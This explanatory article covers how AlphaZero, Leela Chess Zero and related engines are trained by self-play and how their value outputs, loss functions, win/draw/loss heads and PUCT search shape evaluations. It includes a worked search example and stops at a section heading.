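# How AlphaZero-style chess engines evaluate positions, and how far their evaluations can be trusted

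## How a self-play chess engine is built and trained

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move and an evaluation, which is a number for how good one side's position is. AlphaZero, which the research company DeepMind presented in 2017, gets that number from a neural network. So does Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source engine that volunteers have developed using the same design since 2018. Each network learned through self-play, in which the engine played millions of games against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of chess. A training program adjusted the network to fit what happened in those games. Both engines play far better than any human, but their evaluations are still estimates. Chess is unusual in that every position has an exact true value, and the estimates can differ from it.

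Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, and its drawing rules stop every game eventually. Each position therefore has a game-theoretic value, the result that follows when both sides play perfectly: win, draw or loss, written as 1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the side to move. One can derive it by working backwards from finished games. Checkmate is a loss for the side to move and stalemate is a draw. For any other position *s*,

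$$v^*(s) = \max_{a}\,[-v^*(s_a)]$$

where *a* runs over the legal moves and *s_a* is the position after move *a*. The minus sign is there because the opponent then has the move. In words, a position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move hands the opponent a win, and drawn otherwise. Nothing lies in between, and no position is truly worth 0.3.

For positions with few pieces, programmers have carried out this calculation in full and stored the answers in a database called a tablebase. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that tablebases cover positions with up to six and sometimes seven pieces. Most positions in a real game have many more, so the full calculation is infeasible and an engine has to estimate their value.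 Nobody has proved the value even of the starting position, although the paper notes a common belief that it is a draw, citing the former world champions Steinitz and Lasker among others.

### Many cheap evaluations or a few expensive ones

An engine makes up for a rough evaluation by looking ahead. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it tries. Each position in the tree is called a node, and the usual measure of search effort is the number of nodes searched.

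Stockfish, the open-source engine that has dominated computer tournaments since 2020, does very little computation for each position. The version that AlphaZero met in 2017 scored a position on handcrafted features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each score by a tuned weight and added the results. That sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first ran a short extra search to play out any pending captures and checks. Its main search, alpha-beta, assumes best play by both sides and skips every branch that provably cannot change the outcome. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second this way, compared with 80 thousand for AlphaZero. AlphaZero was slower because it ran a large neural network on each position. It compensates by searching more selectively, using the same network to suggest which moves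 to examine.

The engines also combine their evaluations differently. Alpha-beta carries the evaluation at the end of the best line up to the root, while AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has visited below a move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out when averaged, whereas alpha-beta passes the largest errors up to the root. This is a plausible reason for AlphaZero's success, but they ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

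Stockfish has since adopted learned evaluation while keeping its traditional search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that most modern engines do the same, using an "efficiently updated" neural network (NNUE), a small network designed for speed. The Stockfish team's 2026 announcement of version 18 reports speeds of over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, and training on more than 100 billion positions of evaluation data from Leela. Both engines now learn their evaluations, so they differ mostly in size and speed. Stockfish is the obvious engine to check Leela's evaluations against, but where the two agree, it may be because Stockfish was trained on Leela's data.

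### From the board to the outputs

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of planes, 8×8 grids that contain mostly zeros and ones. Each side has six planes, one for each type of piece, that mark where its pieces stand. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven further planes hold the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 8 × 14 + 7 = 119. The board always appears from the viewpoint of the side to move. Leela largely follows this format with 112 planes, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*.

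Castling rights, a possible en passant capture, earlier repetitions and the no-progress counter can affect the true value of a position, because they affect which moves are legal or how soon the game becomes a draw. How the pieces otherwise reached their squares makes no difference to perfect play. The network receives this history anyway, so two move orders that lead to the same position give it different inputs and possibly different outputs. The history seems to add little playing strength. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a Leela network that other researchers had retrained to take only the current board, and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's.

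The input passes through the body of the network, a deep stack of layers that turns the planes into a general description of the position. In AlphaZero, and in Leela's first years, those layers were convolutional. A convolution recomputes each square from the 3×3 block around it, so information travels one square per layer, and a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to affect the description of h8. Leela Chess Zero's documentation of its older networks lists typical depths of 10, 20 and 24 blocks, with two convolutions in each. That is deep enough for information to cross the board, but only step by step. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that this design suited chess less well than Go because chess has long-range pieces.

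Monroe and Chalmers give the same reason for replacing convolutions with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer for chess treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and can combine information from any of them within a single layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which adds to each layer a set of weights, computed from the position, for how much each square should use information from each other square. In one example, these weights direct a rook's square to the squares a rook's move away. In matches between two versions of Leela, the one with a transformer of 191 million parameters was ahead of the one with a convolutional network of 195 million by more than 100 Elo at each of three time controls. (Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64 percent.)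 Because the two networks are so close in size, the architecture is the most likely source of the gain.

Small output modules called heads all take the body's description of the position as input. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. AlphaZero's version covers 4,672 conceivable moves (73 types of move from each of 64 squares), sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head estimates the result of the game for the side to move, as a single number in AlphaZero and as separate chances of a win, draw and loss in Leela. Anything the body fails to represent about the position is therefore missing from both the policy and the value.

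Leela also has a head that predicts how many more moves the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced it, mainly in the hope of shortening wins and reducing "shuffling", the aimless manoeuvring of an engine in a won position. A value head alone doesn't favour faster wins, because a win in five moves and a win in fifty both count as 1.

### The training cycle

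At the start the network has random weights and both heads output noise. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The engine plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search (800 simulations in AlphaZero's case, each of which normally adds one node), which the policy and value outputs steer through a selection rule called PUCT. It then draws a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. Some added noise in the policy at the root keeps the games varied.
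2. For every position, the engine records how the search distributed its visits over the moves. When the game ends, it adds the result: 1, 0 or −1 for whichever side was to move in that position.
3. A training program takes batches of these positions and adjusts the network's weights, so that the value output moves towards the recorded result and the policy towards the recorded visits.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

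The cycle makes progress because the same network plays better with more search than with less or none. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested a frozen network against one fixed opponent and found that its score rose from 32 percent at 200 nodes per move to 75 percent at 1,600. The recorded visits are thus a better guide to good moves than the policy that steered the search. Training on them gives the policy part of that improvement, so the next search starts from a better first guess.

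Game results tie the value head to something outside the network, because the rules of chess determine how each finished game is scored. But these results come only from the engine's own games. AlphaZero used no tablebase or opening book, so its training never compares a position with its game-theoretic value. If the engine mishandles a certain kind of ending with either colour, won positions of that kind are recorded as draws, and the value head learns to predict a draw. Only better play in later games can correct the error.

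AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games and 64 to adjust the network. The network was updated 700,000 times, on 4,096 positions each time, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours. In AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for Go, a new network generated games only after winning more than 55 percent of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped that test and always generated games with the latest weights.

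### AlphaZero and Leela since 2017

DeepMind posted the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017. It reported a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the version used was a year old, had too little memory and had to play at a fixed minute per move, which made its time management useless. The final paper, which appeared in *Science* in December 2018, met most of these objections with a 1,000-game match under tournament conditions. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders who want to test this type of evaluation mostly have to use Leela.

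Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the Leela project, which went public in January 2018. Volunteers' computers supplied the self-play games, more than 2.5 billion by June 2025. Leela first played in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading computer tournament, in April 2018 and won one of its 28 games. It beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the TCEC final in May 2019 and won again in 2020. Stockfish then acquired its neural evaluation, and Leela has lost every TCEC season final between the two since.

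Leela switched to transformers in 2022. Monroe and colleagues credit the new networks with three tournament victories ahead of Stockfish (TCEC Cup 11 and the TCEC Swiss events 6 and 7) and say Leela is often a close runner-up. Its 2026 results were weaker, with third place in TCEC's premier division and fifth and ninth in the rapid and bullet events of Chess.com's championship. Leela's latest stable release, v0.32.1, dates from November 2025, while Stockfish reached version 19 in September 2026.

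The way Leela's networks learn has changed too. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on stored self-play games from an April 2024 training run, in which an earlier transformer had played at 600 nodes per move. They used only games from after that transformer's strength had levelled off. Reusing stored games avoids the part of the cycle that takes the most compute, because each self-play position requires hundreds of network evaluations. Returning to live self-play has proved hard. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), an April repost of an update from the Leela team, describes several attempts to train the large BT4 network this way, all of which only regained its previous strength. The team also reports interruptions to training since January, after a storage server failed to come back online following a data-centre move, so it is hard to say whether the method has reached its limit or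 was held back by the interruptions.

Leela is a search program with an exchangeable network file, and contributors have trained many networks on the project's data, as Leela Chess Zero's blog describes. A finding about Leela's evaluations therefore applies primarily to the network that produced them. For example, much of the work on Leela's internals concerns a transformer named T82. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes T82 as having 15 layers and using 768 numbers to represent each square.

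### A self-play engine for $43

In a September 2026 paper, Braun describes training a network from random weights in two and a half days on one rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The rental cost $43.20, not counting the cost of developing the method. The engine played about a fourteenth as many games as AlphaZero.

| | AlphaZero | Monroe and colleagues' Leela network | Braun's engine |
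|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 119 planes: current position and 7 earlier ones | 64 squares: current position and 7 earlier ones | 52 planes: current position and the last 8 moves |
| Body | Convolutional | Transformer, 191 million parameters | Convolutional, 6.32 million parameters |
| Value output | One number | Win, draw, loss | Win, draw, loss |
| Nodes per move in training games | 800 | 600 | 300, rising to 600 |
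| Training games | 44 million, live self-play | Stored games from a 2024 run | 3.25 million, live self-play |

Most of Braun's changes to the cycle save computing time. About half the games begin after a few random opening moves. The others resume from archived positions where the search had found a promising move that the engine did not play in the original game. Finished games go into a store that grows towards 20 million positions, and training favours positions where the search most changed the policy's initial move probabilities. Unlike AlphaZero's, the network also trains on mirror images of positions, with kingside and queenside castling rights swapped. An extra output head that predicts the remaining length of the game helps train the network's shared layers, and Braun removes it before play.

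The finished engine reached 1,658 Elo when it played the move its policy rated highest, without search, and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 nodes per move, which takes an estimated few seconds. Both figures come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, an old version, set to search a fixed number of nodes. The Elo scale is based on a single published calibration, so the figures can't be compared with other rating lists. At the smaller node budgets, the estimate varies by up to about 130 points depending on the opponent. The difference of nearly 1,600 points is too large for these uncertainties to explain, and it comes from search alone, since the network was unchanged.

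Braun is unusually open about failures, several of which affect how far the outputs can be trusted. The copy of the network used for play does most of its arithmetic in eight-bit numbers to run faster. The software that converts the trained network into this form once reported success but produced a copy with badly distorted move probabilities. Only a direct comparison of the two networks on real positions revealed the fault. In another case, the training program replaced the active network with a larger one that predicted the stored games better but was about 270 Elo weaker. The larger network predicted better because it had trained more on the same data. Braun has since used matches to decide whether to replace the active network.

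The most instructive failure in training Braun's engine came from how it labeled unfinished games. Self-play games need stopping rules, and a game stopped early must be given an estimated result. AlphaZero counted games that exceeded a length limit as draws. Braun's engine instead evaluates the last position by search and records that evaluation as the outcome. To save time, an earlier version searched the late phase of long games only briefly and left those positions out of the main training data. As a result, the network had little chance to learn how to finish won endings. More games reached the limit, and the estimate from a shallow search became the label for every recorded position in them. At the worst stage, around 30 percent of games hit the limit and 36 to 38 percent of new training positions had such labels. The engine recovered after Braun restored fully searched endings and changed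 several other settings at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Resignation carries a similar risk because a resigned game is recorded as a loss even if the position was defensible. Braun disables resignation in a fifth of all games, uses those games to estimate how often resigning would have been a mistake, and aims to keep that rate at or below 2.5 percent.

To favour quick wins, Braun's training program adjusts even correct results before the network learns from them. It blends each result with equal chances of win, draw and loss, multiplying the true result's share by 0.998 for every half-move left in the game. For a position 100 half-moves before a victory, the network's target value is therefore about 0.82 instead of 1. Braun has not established that this helps.

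## What the value output means

The network learns who is winning only from its training data, so its value output is the number that best fits the targets in that data. AlphaZero's targets are the results of self-play games. A value of 0.7 is therefore a forecast of how such games end, and it can be a good forecast even when the position is a forced win.

### What the loss function rewards

A training program adjusts the network to minimise a number called the loss. For one position from a self-play game, Silver and colleagues define it as

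$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (*z* − *v*)² compares the value output *v* with the recorded result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the side to move. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 when the network predicts a certain win and the side to move loses. The middle term compares **π**, the share of search visits that each move received, with **p**, the policy's probabilities. It is large when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights *θ*, multiplied by a small constant *c*. It discourages extreme weights, which can let a network memorise individual games.

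Only (*z* − *v*)² involves the value output. The same position can lead to different results in different games, so let *m* be the average result from position *s*. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(z-v)^2 \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[(z-m)^2 \mid s] + (m-v)^2$$

The expected squared error between the game result *z* and the network's output *v* is the variance of *z* plus (*m* − *v*)², where *m* is the mean result. (The cross term drops out because *z* − *m* averages to zero.) The network's output doesn't affect the variance, so training can only reduce (*m* − *v*)², which is zero when *v* = *m*. Squared error therefore trains the value head towards the mean result, which equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Silver and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which estimated the probability of winning, on the assumption that every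 game of Go has a winner.

Suppose a position is a win with perfect play, but the engine wins it in 70 percent of its self-play games and draws the rest. The true value is 1, but an output of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an output of 0.7. Training to minimise this error therefore moves the output towards 0.7 instead of the true value.

A WDL head needs a different loss, because it outputs three probabilities. Braun uses cross-entropy. If *q* holds the actual frequencies of win, draw and loss from a position, and *r* holds the network's three outputs, the expected loss is

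$$-\sum_k q_k \log r_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

The network does not affect the first sum on the right. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when *r* = *q*, so the best output is the full distribution of results. The same argument applies to the policy, whose best output is the average share of visits that each move receives.

These are the best possible outputs, and a real network only approximates them. Most middlegame positions occur once in the training data, with one result, so the network has to pool results from positions it represents similarly. If one type of position is always won in self-play and another, equally common type is always drawn, but the network can't distinguish them, the output that minimises the loss is 0.5 for both. An intermediate value can therefore reflect an uncertain outcome or a failure to distinguish positions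 with different outcomes. The final layer also rules out complete certainty. According to Leela Chess Zero's network documentation, the older scalar head ends in a tanh function, whose output is always between −1 and 1, and the WDL head ends in a softmax, which produces three positive numbers that add up to 1.

Some sources put the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, with a draw at 0.5. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reports that AlphaZero's search used this scale, contrary to what Leela's developers had understood from the preprint. Doubling such a number and subtracting 1 converts it to the scale used here.

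### Three readings of the same number

People use "the value of a position" for three different quantities. The first is the game-theoretic value, which depends only on the rules and is always −1, 0 or 1. The second is the self-play value, which is the average result when the engine plays itself from that position under training conditions. It can be anything from −1 to 1, and it changes when the engine improves. The third is the expected result between two particular players, such as two club players in a blitz game or a grandmaster and a beginner.

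Training targets the self-play value because *z* comes from self-play. In the example above, an output of 0.7 is exactly right as a forecast of self-play but 0.3 below the true value. Only better play will close that gap, not more training on the same games.

We also cannot tell from a value of 0.7 whether it is higher or lower than the position's game-theoretic result. A theoretical draw that the defender lost 70 percent of the time in self-play would have the same value. If both sides played perfectly, every game would end in the game-theoretic result, and the self-play value would equal it.

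The expected result depends on the conditions of play. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules, then had each version play itself at different speeds. In ordinary chess, White scored 54.1 percent in self-play games at the end of training, 51.8 percent at one second per move and 50.8 percent at one minute per move. As values for White, these are 0.082, 0.036 and 0.016. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, its game-theoretic value was 0 throughout. The one-minute figure comes from only 1,000 games, so the last drop, on its own, could be due to chance. But White's score fell at both steps under all ten sets of rules, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

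Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, a 2023 post, gives the draw probability from the starting position as about 58 percent for several networks that were strong at the time. Under perfect play it is presumably 100 percent. Both figures can be right, because the 58 percent describes games between imperfect players who also make some moves at random.

The same release lets users adjust the forecast for particular players. The user enters White's rating and the rating difference, and the program changes the three probabilities. It forecasts more draws for stronger players and shifts the forecast towards the higher-rated side. The ratings are for fast games, and the post suggests adding 50 Elo for each doubling of thinking time. The program corrects the network's self-play forecast without changing the network. The post calls the adjusted forecasts more realistic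 but includes no test of them against real games.

One could also train on the games of the players in question. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the weights of Leela's BT4 network and trained additional layers on human games from the website Lichess, with a text prompt that can include the players' ratings. They mainly wanted to predict human moves, but one version also predicts the result of the game. It is trained to predict the outcome between humans, which can differ widely from Leela's self-play value for the same position.

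### Why Leela predicts draws separately

A single value doesn't show how likely a draw is. In self-play, the side to move might win 5 percent of games from a blocked position, draw 90 percent and lose 5 percent. From a sharp position with mutual attacks, it might win 45 percent, draw 10 percent and lose 45 percent. Both positions have a value of 0, so a scalar head trained on squared error should output 0 for both. The positions then differ only in the average squared error that the network can't remove, which is 0.10 for the blocked position and 0.90 for the sharp one.

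Training with cross-entropy on win/draw/loss (WDL) probabilities pushes the network to distinguish the two positions. If it outputs 5/90/5 for the sharp position, its expected loss is 2.71, compared with 0.95 for the correct 45/10/45.

Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Value calculations for win/draw/loss*, made this case on Leela's forum in May 2018. His example compares forecasts of 20/50/30 and 45/0/55, which both have a value of −0.1. If the game ends in a draw, a scalar head receives the same correction for either one. Measured on the three probabilities separately, the mean squared error is 0.13 for the forecast that allowed for a draw and 0.50 for the one that ruled it out. Kirkpatrick expected a network that learns this distinction to understand chess better and so to find better moves. (A reply pointed out that the project was already discussing the idea.)

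Leela made the change in 2019. The 2023 post dates it to version 0.21 in February, while Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, from 2020, says all networks since July 2019 have the new head. Presumably the program supported the new head a few months before the networks used it.

The 2020 post illustrates the benefit with two drawn games from the TCEC 17 Superfinal against Stockfish. In game 53, Stockfish displayed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50 and Leela gave both sides substantial winning chances. In game 71, Leela forecast an almost certain draw from early on. A single score near 0 would have made the two games look much the same. Two draws can't show whether Leela's winning chances in game 53 were realistic. Testing that would take many games with similar forecasts.

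Whether WDL also makes an engine stronger is less clear. Braun switched from a scalar to a WDL head too, but has no surviving experiment that isolates the effect on playing strength. In normal play, the search doesn't use the draw probability. It converts the three outputs into one number, in the simplest case *W* − *L*, so the blocked position and the sharp one again get the same value.

Since March 2020, Leela has had a setting that changes the score of a draw, so that the engine seeks or avoids draws. The project also trained a test network only on Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. According to the 2023 post, the draw setting worked less well than the developers had hoped, partly because it barely changed Leela's choice of openings.

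### Why the best move can raise the evaluation

Self-play values obey an identity that differs from the rule for game-theoretic values. Write *V*(*s*) for the self-play value of position *s*, and *μ*(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the engine plays move *a* there in a training game. After that move, the expected result for the opponent is *V*(*s_a*), so for the player who made it the expected result is −*V*(*s_a*). Averaging over the moves gives

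$$V(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,[-V(s_a)]$$

The game-theoretic rule takes the maximum over moves, while this rule takes an average. Under the maximum, playing the best move never changes the value, so a won position is worth 1 before and after the winning move. Under the average, playing the best move can raise the value, because it removes the chance that the engine will choose something worse.

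Suppose the 70 percent example comes down to one decision, in which one move always leads to a win for the engine and every other move leads to a draw. If the engine finds the winning move 70 percent of the time, the value before the move is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and after the winning move it is 1. Both values are correct forecasts of self-play, though a user who sees the evaluation jump by 0.3 may conclude that the engine misjudged the earlier position.

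The possible size of such a jump has a limit. Let *b* be the value after the best move for the player who made it, *o* the average value after the other moves, and *p* the probability that the engine plays the best move. Then *V*(*s*) = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*o*, and the rise is

$$b - V(s) = (1-p)(b-o) \le 2(1-p)$$

because two values can differ by at most 2. If the engine plays the best move 95 percent of the time, the value can rise by no more than 0.1. The rise also can't be negative, since an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Exact self-play values therefore stay the same or go up after the best move, while over all the moves the engine might play, the gains and losses cancel out.

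The identity requires *μ* to describe the moves actually played in training, including random ones, and assumes that later play doesn't depend on how the game reached a position. It also treats the engine as a single fixed player. The Leela Chess Zero project learned from the published details that AlphaZero trained on positions from its most recent million games, which several successive versions of the network had played. The identity holds for the exact self-play values, but the network only estimates these. It evaluates *s* and each *s_a* separately, and no term in AlphaZero's loss compares the two outputs.

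### How the training target is built

In training games, the engine chooses some of its moves at random, which matters a great deal for the value. The probability of playing a move is usually proportional to *N*^(1/*τ*), where *N* is the number of visits the move received in the search and *τ* is a setting called temperature. At *τ* = 1, a move with an eighth of the visits has a one in eight chance of being played, even if the search has just found that it loses a piece. In matches, AlphaZero played the most visited move.

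These random errors don't always balance out. In a drawn ending where only one side has any chance of winning, they turn some draws into wins for that side and almost never into losses. The self-play value for that side is then above 0, and the evaluations of a network that learns it will look too high when the opponent stops blundering. The AlphaZero preprint describes the randomness as applying to every move, but the pseudocode that DeepMind released in 2018 limits it to the first 15 moves by each player, as do Tomašev and colleagues in their training. In the Leela post from December 2018, the developers said they thought random blunders had made their engine's evaluations too high in drawn positions, and they expected the 15-move limit to improve endgame play. They did not yet have results from a network trained that way.

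Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers demonstrated the problem in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, using a task with an obvious solution. Their agent moves along a corridor and receives 0.1 if it reaches the far end. Stepping off sideways ends the game, with 0 on one side and −1 on the other. The best policy is always to move right. But an exploring agent will sometimes step off on the −1 side, and each such game lowers the recorded value of every earlier square. If exploration led to a −1 exit with a probability of 10 percent at each of eight steps, and never to a 0 exit, the average result from the start would be about −0.53, although best play earns 0.1. After 40,000 games, the agent trained on game results still failed to choose "right" in every square.

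Willemsen and colleagues also tested a target that leaves out the exploratory moves. After each search, they followed the most visited moves down the tree to the last position and used the network's value there as the target. This was the only one of four targets that led to the correct move in every square.

The corridor is an extreme case that they designed to punish exploration. They also tried the targets on two real games, Connect Four and a small version of Breakthrough, but not on chess. Programs trained on any of the three alternatives to the game result learned faster and ended up stronger than those trained on the result itself, but differed little from each other, so removing exploration completely doesn't seem to be essential.

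Leela keeps the random moves, but its 2023 post describes a "deblunder" function that corrects the effect of deliberately induced blunders on the training data. The function is part of the rescorer, a program that processes stored games before training. The developers also tuned how the temperature changes during a game. The more completely the correction works, the closer the training target comes to the expected result of the engine's normal play.

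Others who train on Leela's data face the same problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes training a small NNUE network on this data. Because the data contained "several temperature blunders", the developers made less use of the first 50 half-moves of each game. This seemed to help, though they did not test it exhaustively.

A further option is to replace part of the game result with the search's own evaluation. If *λ* is the share given to the search value *Q*, the target becomes

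$$y = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,Q$$

and the best output under squared error is the same mixture of their averages. If the search already sees most of the win in the 70 percent example and returns *Q* = 0.9, an equal mixture moves the target from 0.7 to 0.8.

*Q* is appealing as a training target because it is less noisy than a single game result, which is always 1, 0 or −1, while *Q* averages hundreds of network evaluations. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, the Leela developer Cyanogenoid (2018) compares training on *Q* to training a small network on the outputs of a stronger one, with the search acting as the stronger network. Cyanogenoid had tried the standard version of that method on a collection of computer chess games. A small network that learned from a large one closed about half the gap between them in policy loss and in value error. This is only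 indirect evidence for training on *Q*, because the large network was separate and fully trained.

Unlike game results, *Q* consists mostly of the network's own outputs, so an error in the network can enter the training target and reinforce itself. *Q* also misses anything beyond the depth of the search. For these reasons, Cyanogenoid recommends averaging *Q* with the game result, following earlier experiments at Oracle.

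Braun's engine uses a milder mixture, in which the search value makes up at most 10 percent of the target. In games that reach the length limit, the outcome comes entirely from a search. Braun compared this with other estimates by playing such games on to the end. At a later stage of training, a search of the position at the limit had a Brier score (the squared error of the three probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.193, compared with 0.388 for an estimate from the material on the board. Braun also discounts distant wins, so a value of 0.8 may mean a certain win that is still far away.

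Finally, a network may learn from games that another network played. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) distinguishes two types of Leela network. T networks learn from their own self-play, as AlphaZero did. J networks learn from T networks' games, and they were the stronger type, which Leela used in tournaments. Monroe and colleagues likewise trained their transformer on an earlier network's stored games, so its value output forecasts how the earlier network would do at 600 nodes per move. If the newer network would win the 70 percent position 85 times out of 100, training on the old games still pulls its value towards 0.7.

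## How policy and search turn a first guess into an evaluation

One run of the network on the current position gives a value and a probability for each legal move, called the policy. Both are first guesses. The search then runs the network on hundreds or millions of positions that could follow and averages their values. The policy determines where most of those runs go, so it affects the evaluation even though it doesn't estimate who is winning.

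### The search loop

Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes a loop of three steps. One pass through the loop is a visit.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program picks a move with the PUCT rule, goes to the resulting position, picks again, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Evaluate.** The network runs once on the new position. Its policy output becomes the starting preference, or prior, for each move there. If the game is over in that position, the rules supply the value and the network isn't needed.
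3. **Back up.** The program passes the value back along the path to the root. At each position on the way, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value, Q.

The value changes sign at every step up, because the network always evaluates from the viewpoint of the side to move. Suppose White plays a move, Black replies, and the network gives the new position 0.3 for White. That visit counts as −0.3 when the program compares Black's replies and as 0.3 when it compares White's moves at the root. If a position has *N* visits and an average of *Q*, a new value *v* (with the right sign) changes the average to

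$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \frac{v - Q}{N + 1}$$

The more visits a position already has, the less a new one can change its average.

Some details of Leela's search affect what Q means. When two move orders lead to the same position, the standard search stores it as two nodes, each with its own visits and Q. The two nodes can share a network output because the program caches recent outputs. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default cache setting ignores the preceding moves, so a position may receive an output computed for the same position with a different history. The search also scores a position as a draw the second time it occurs, although the rules require a third occurrence.

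Graphics cards work efficiently only on many positions at once, so the program has to select several before it knows the value of the first. Leela adds these pending visits to the visit counts but leaves Q unchanged, which steers the next selections towards other moves. According to the documentation, large batches may make the engine slightly weaker, especially in short searches.

After each move in the game, the program keeps the part of the search tree below that move and deletes the rest. The next evaluation therefore starts from the visits the new position has already received.

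### The selection rule

PUCT gives each move a score and selects the move with the highest:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far below move *a*, for the player choosing the move. *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, *N*(*a*) is its number of visits, and *N* is the number of visits to the position where the player is choosing. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term.

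The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it through √*N*. The search therefore tries a move with a high prior early, but keeps visiting it only if its Q stays high enough.

Leela's default for *c* is 1.75, and the program raises it slowly as visits accumulate. Leela also flattens the policy with a temperature of 1.36 before using it, which turns priors of 60, 30 and 10 percent into about 54, 32 and 14 percent. This makes the search a little broader than it would be with the network's original priors.

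### A worked example

Suppose an invented position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with policy priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, every visit below A returns 0.1, every visit below B returns 0.5 and every visit below C returns −0.2, all from the viewpoint of the player to move. The example uses *c* = 1.5, ignores the temperature and counts an unvisited move as 0. The network evaluates the position at 0.2, and that evaluation counts as a visit to the root, so *N* starts at 1.

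| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move selected | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.34 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.37 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
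| 8 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 | B | 3, 5, 0 |

On the third visit, for example, *N* is 3 and √*N* is 1.73. A has two visits, so its score is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.73 / 3 = 0.62. B has none, so its score is 0 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.78. The search now tries B for the first time, only because A's bonus has shrunk. It has no information yet about B's value. The visit returns 0.5, and from then on B's higher Q makes up for its lower prior. B overtakes A on the fifth visit and stays ahead from the seventh. The search first tries C on the twentieth visit.

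The average at the root starts at the network's 0.2, drops to 0.13 after two visits to A, and reaches 0.33 after eight visits. The values below each move stayed constant, so the average changed only because the mix of visits changed.

The root average is still well below 0.5, the value of the best move. It catches up as B's share of the visits grows. In a long search the scores of the visited moves level out at a common value *S*, because any move that rises above the others gets the next visit and loses some of its bonus. Setting each score equal to *S* gives

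$$1 + N(a) = \frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}}{S - Q(a)}$$

A move's visits are therefore proportional to its prior and inversely proportional to the distance between its Q and *S*. For a move that is clearly worse than the best move, this distance stays roughly constant, so its visits grow only with √*N* and its share of the total shrinks. After 10,000 visits in the example, A has about 220, C has about 20 and B has the rest. The root average is then 0.49.

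The same levelling appears in a real search of the starting position, printed in Leela Chess Zero's technical explanation from 2019. After 831 visits, the visits per move ranged from 11 for 1.g4 to 128 for 1.e4, yet the PUCT scores of all twenty moves lay between 0.101 and 0.115. 1.c4 had a slightly lower prior than 1.Nf3 (6.6 percent against 7.1), but the network gave the position after 1.c4 a higher value (0.054 against 0.034), and 1.c4 had received more visits (84 against 73).

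### Moves that the search has not tried

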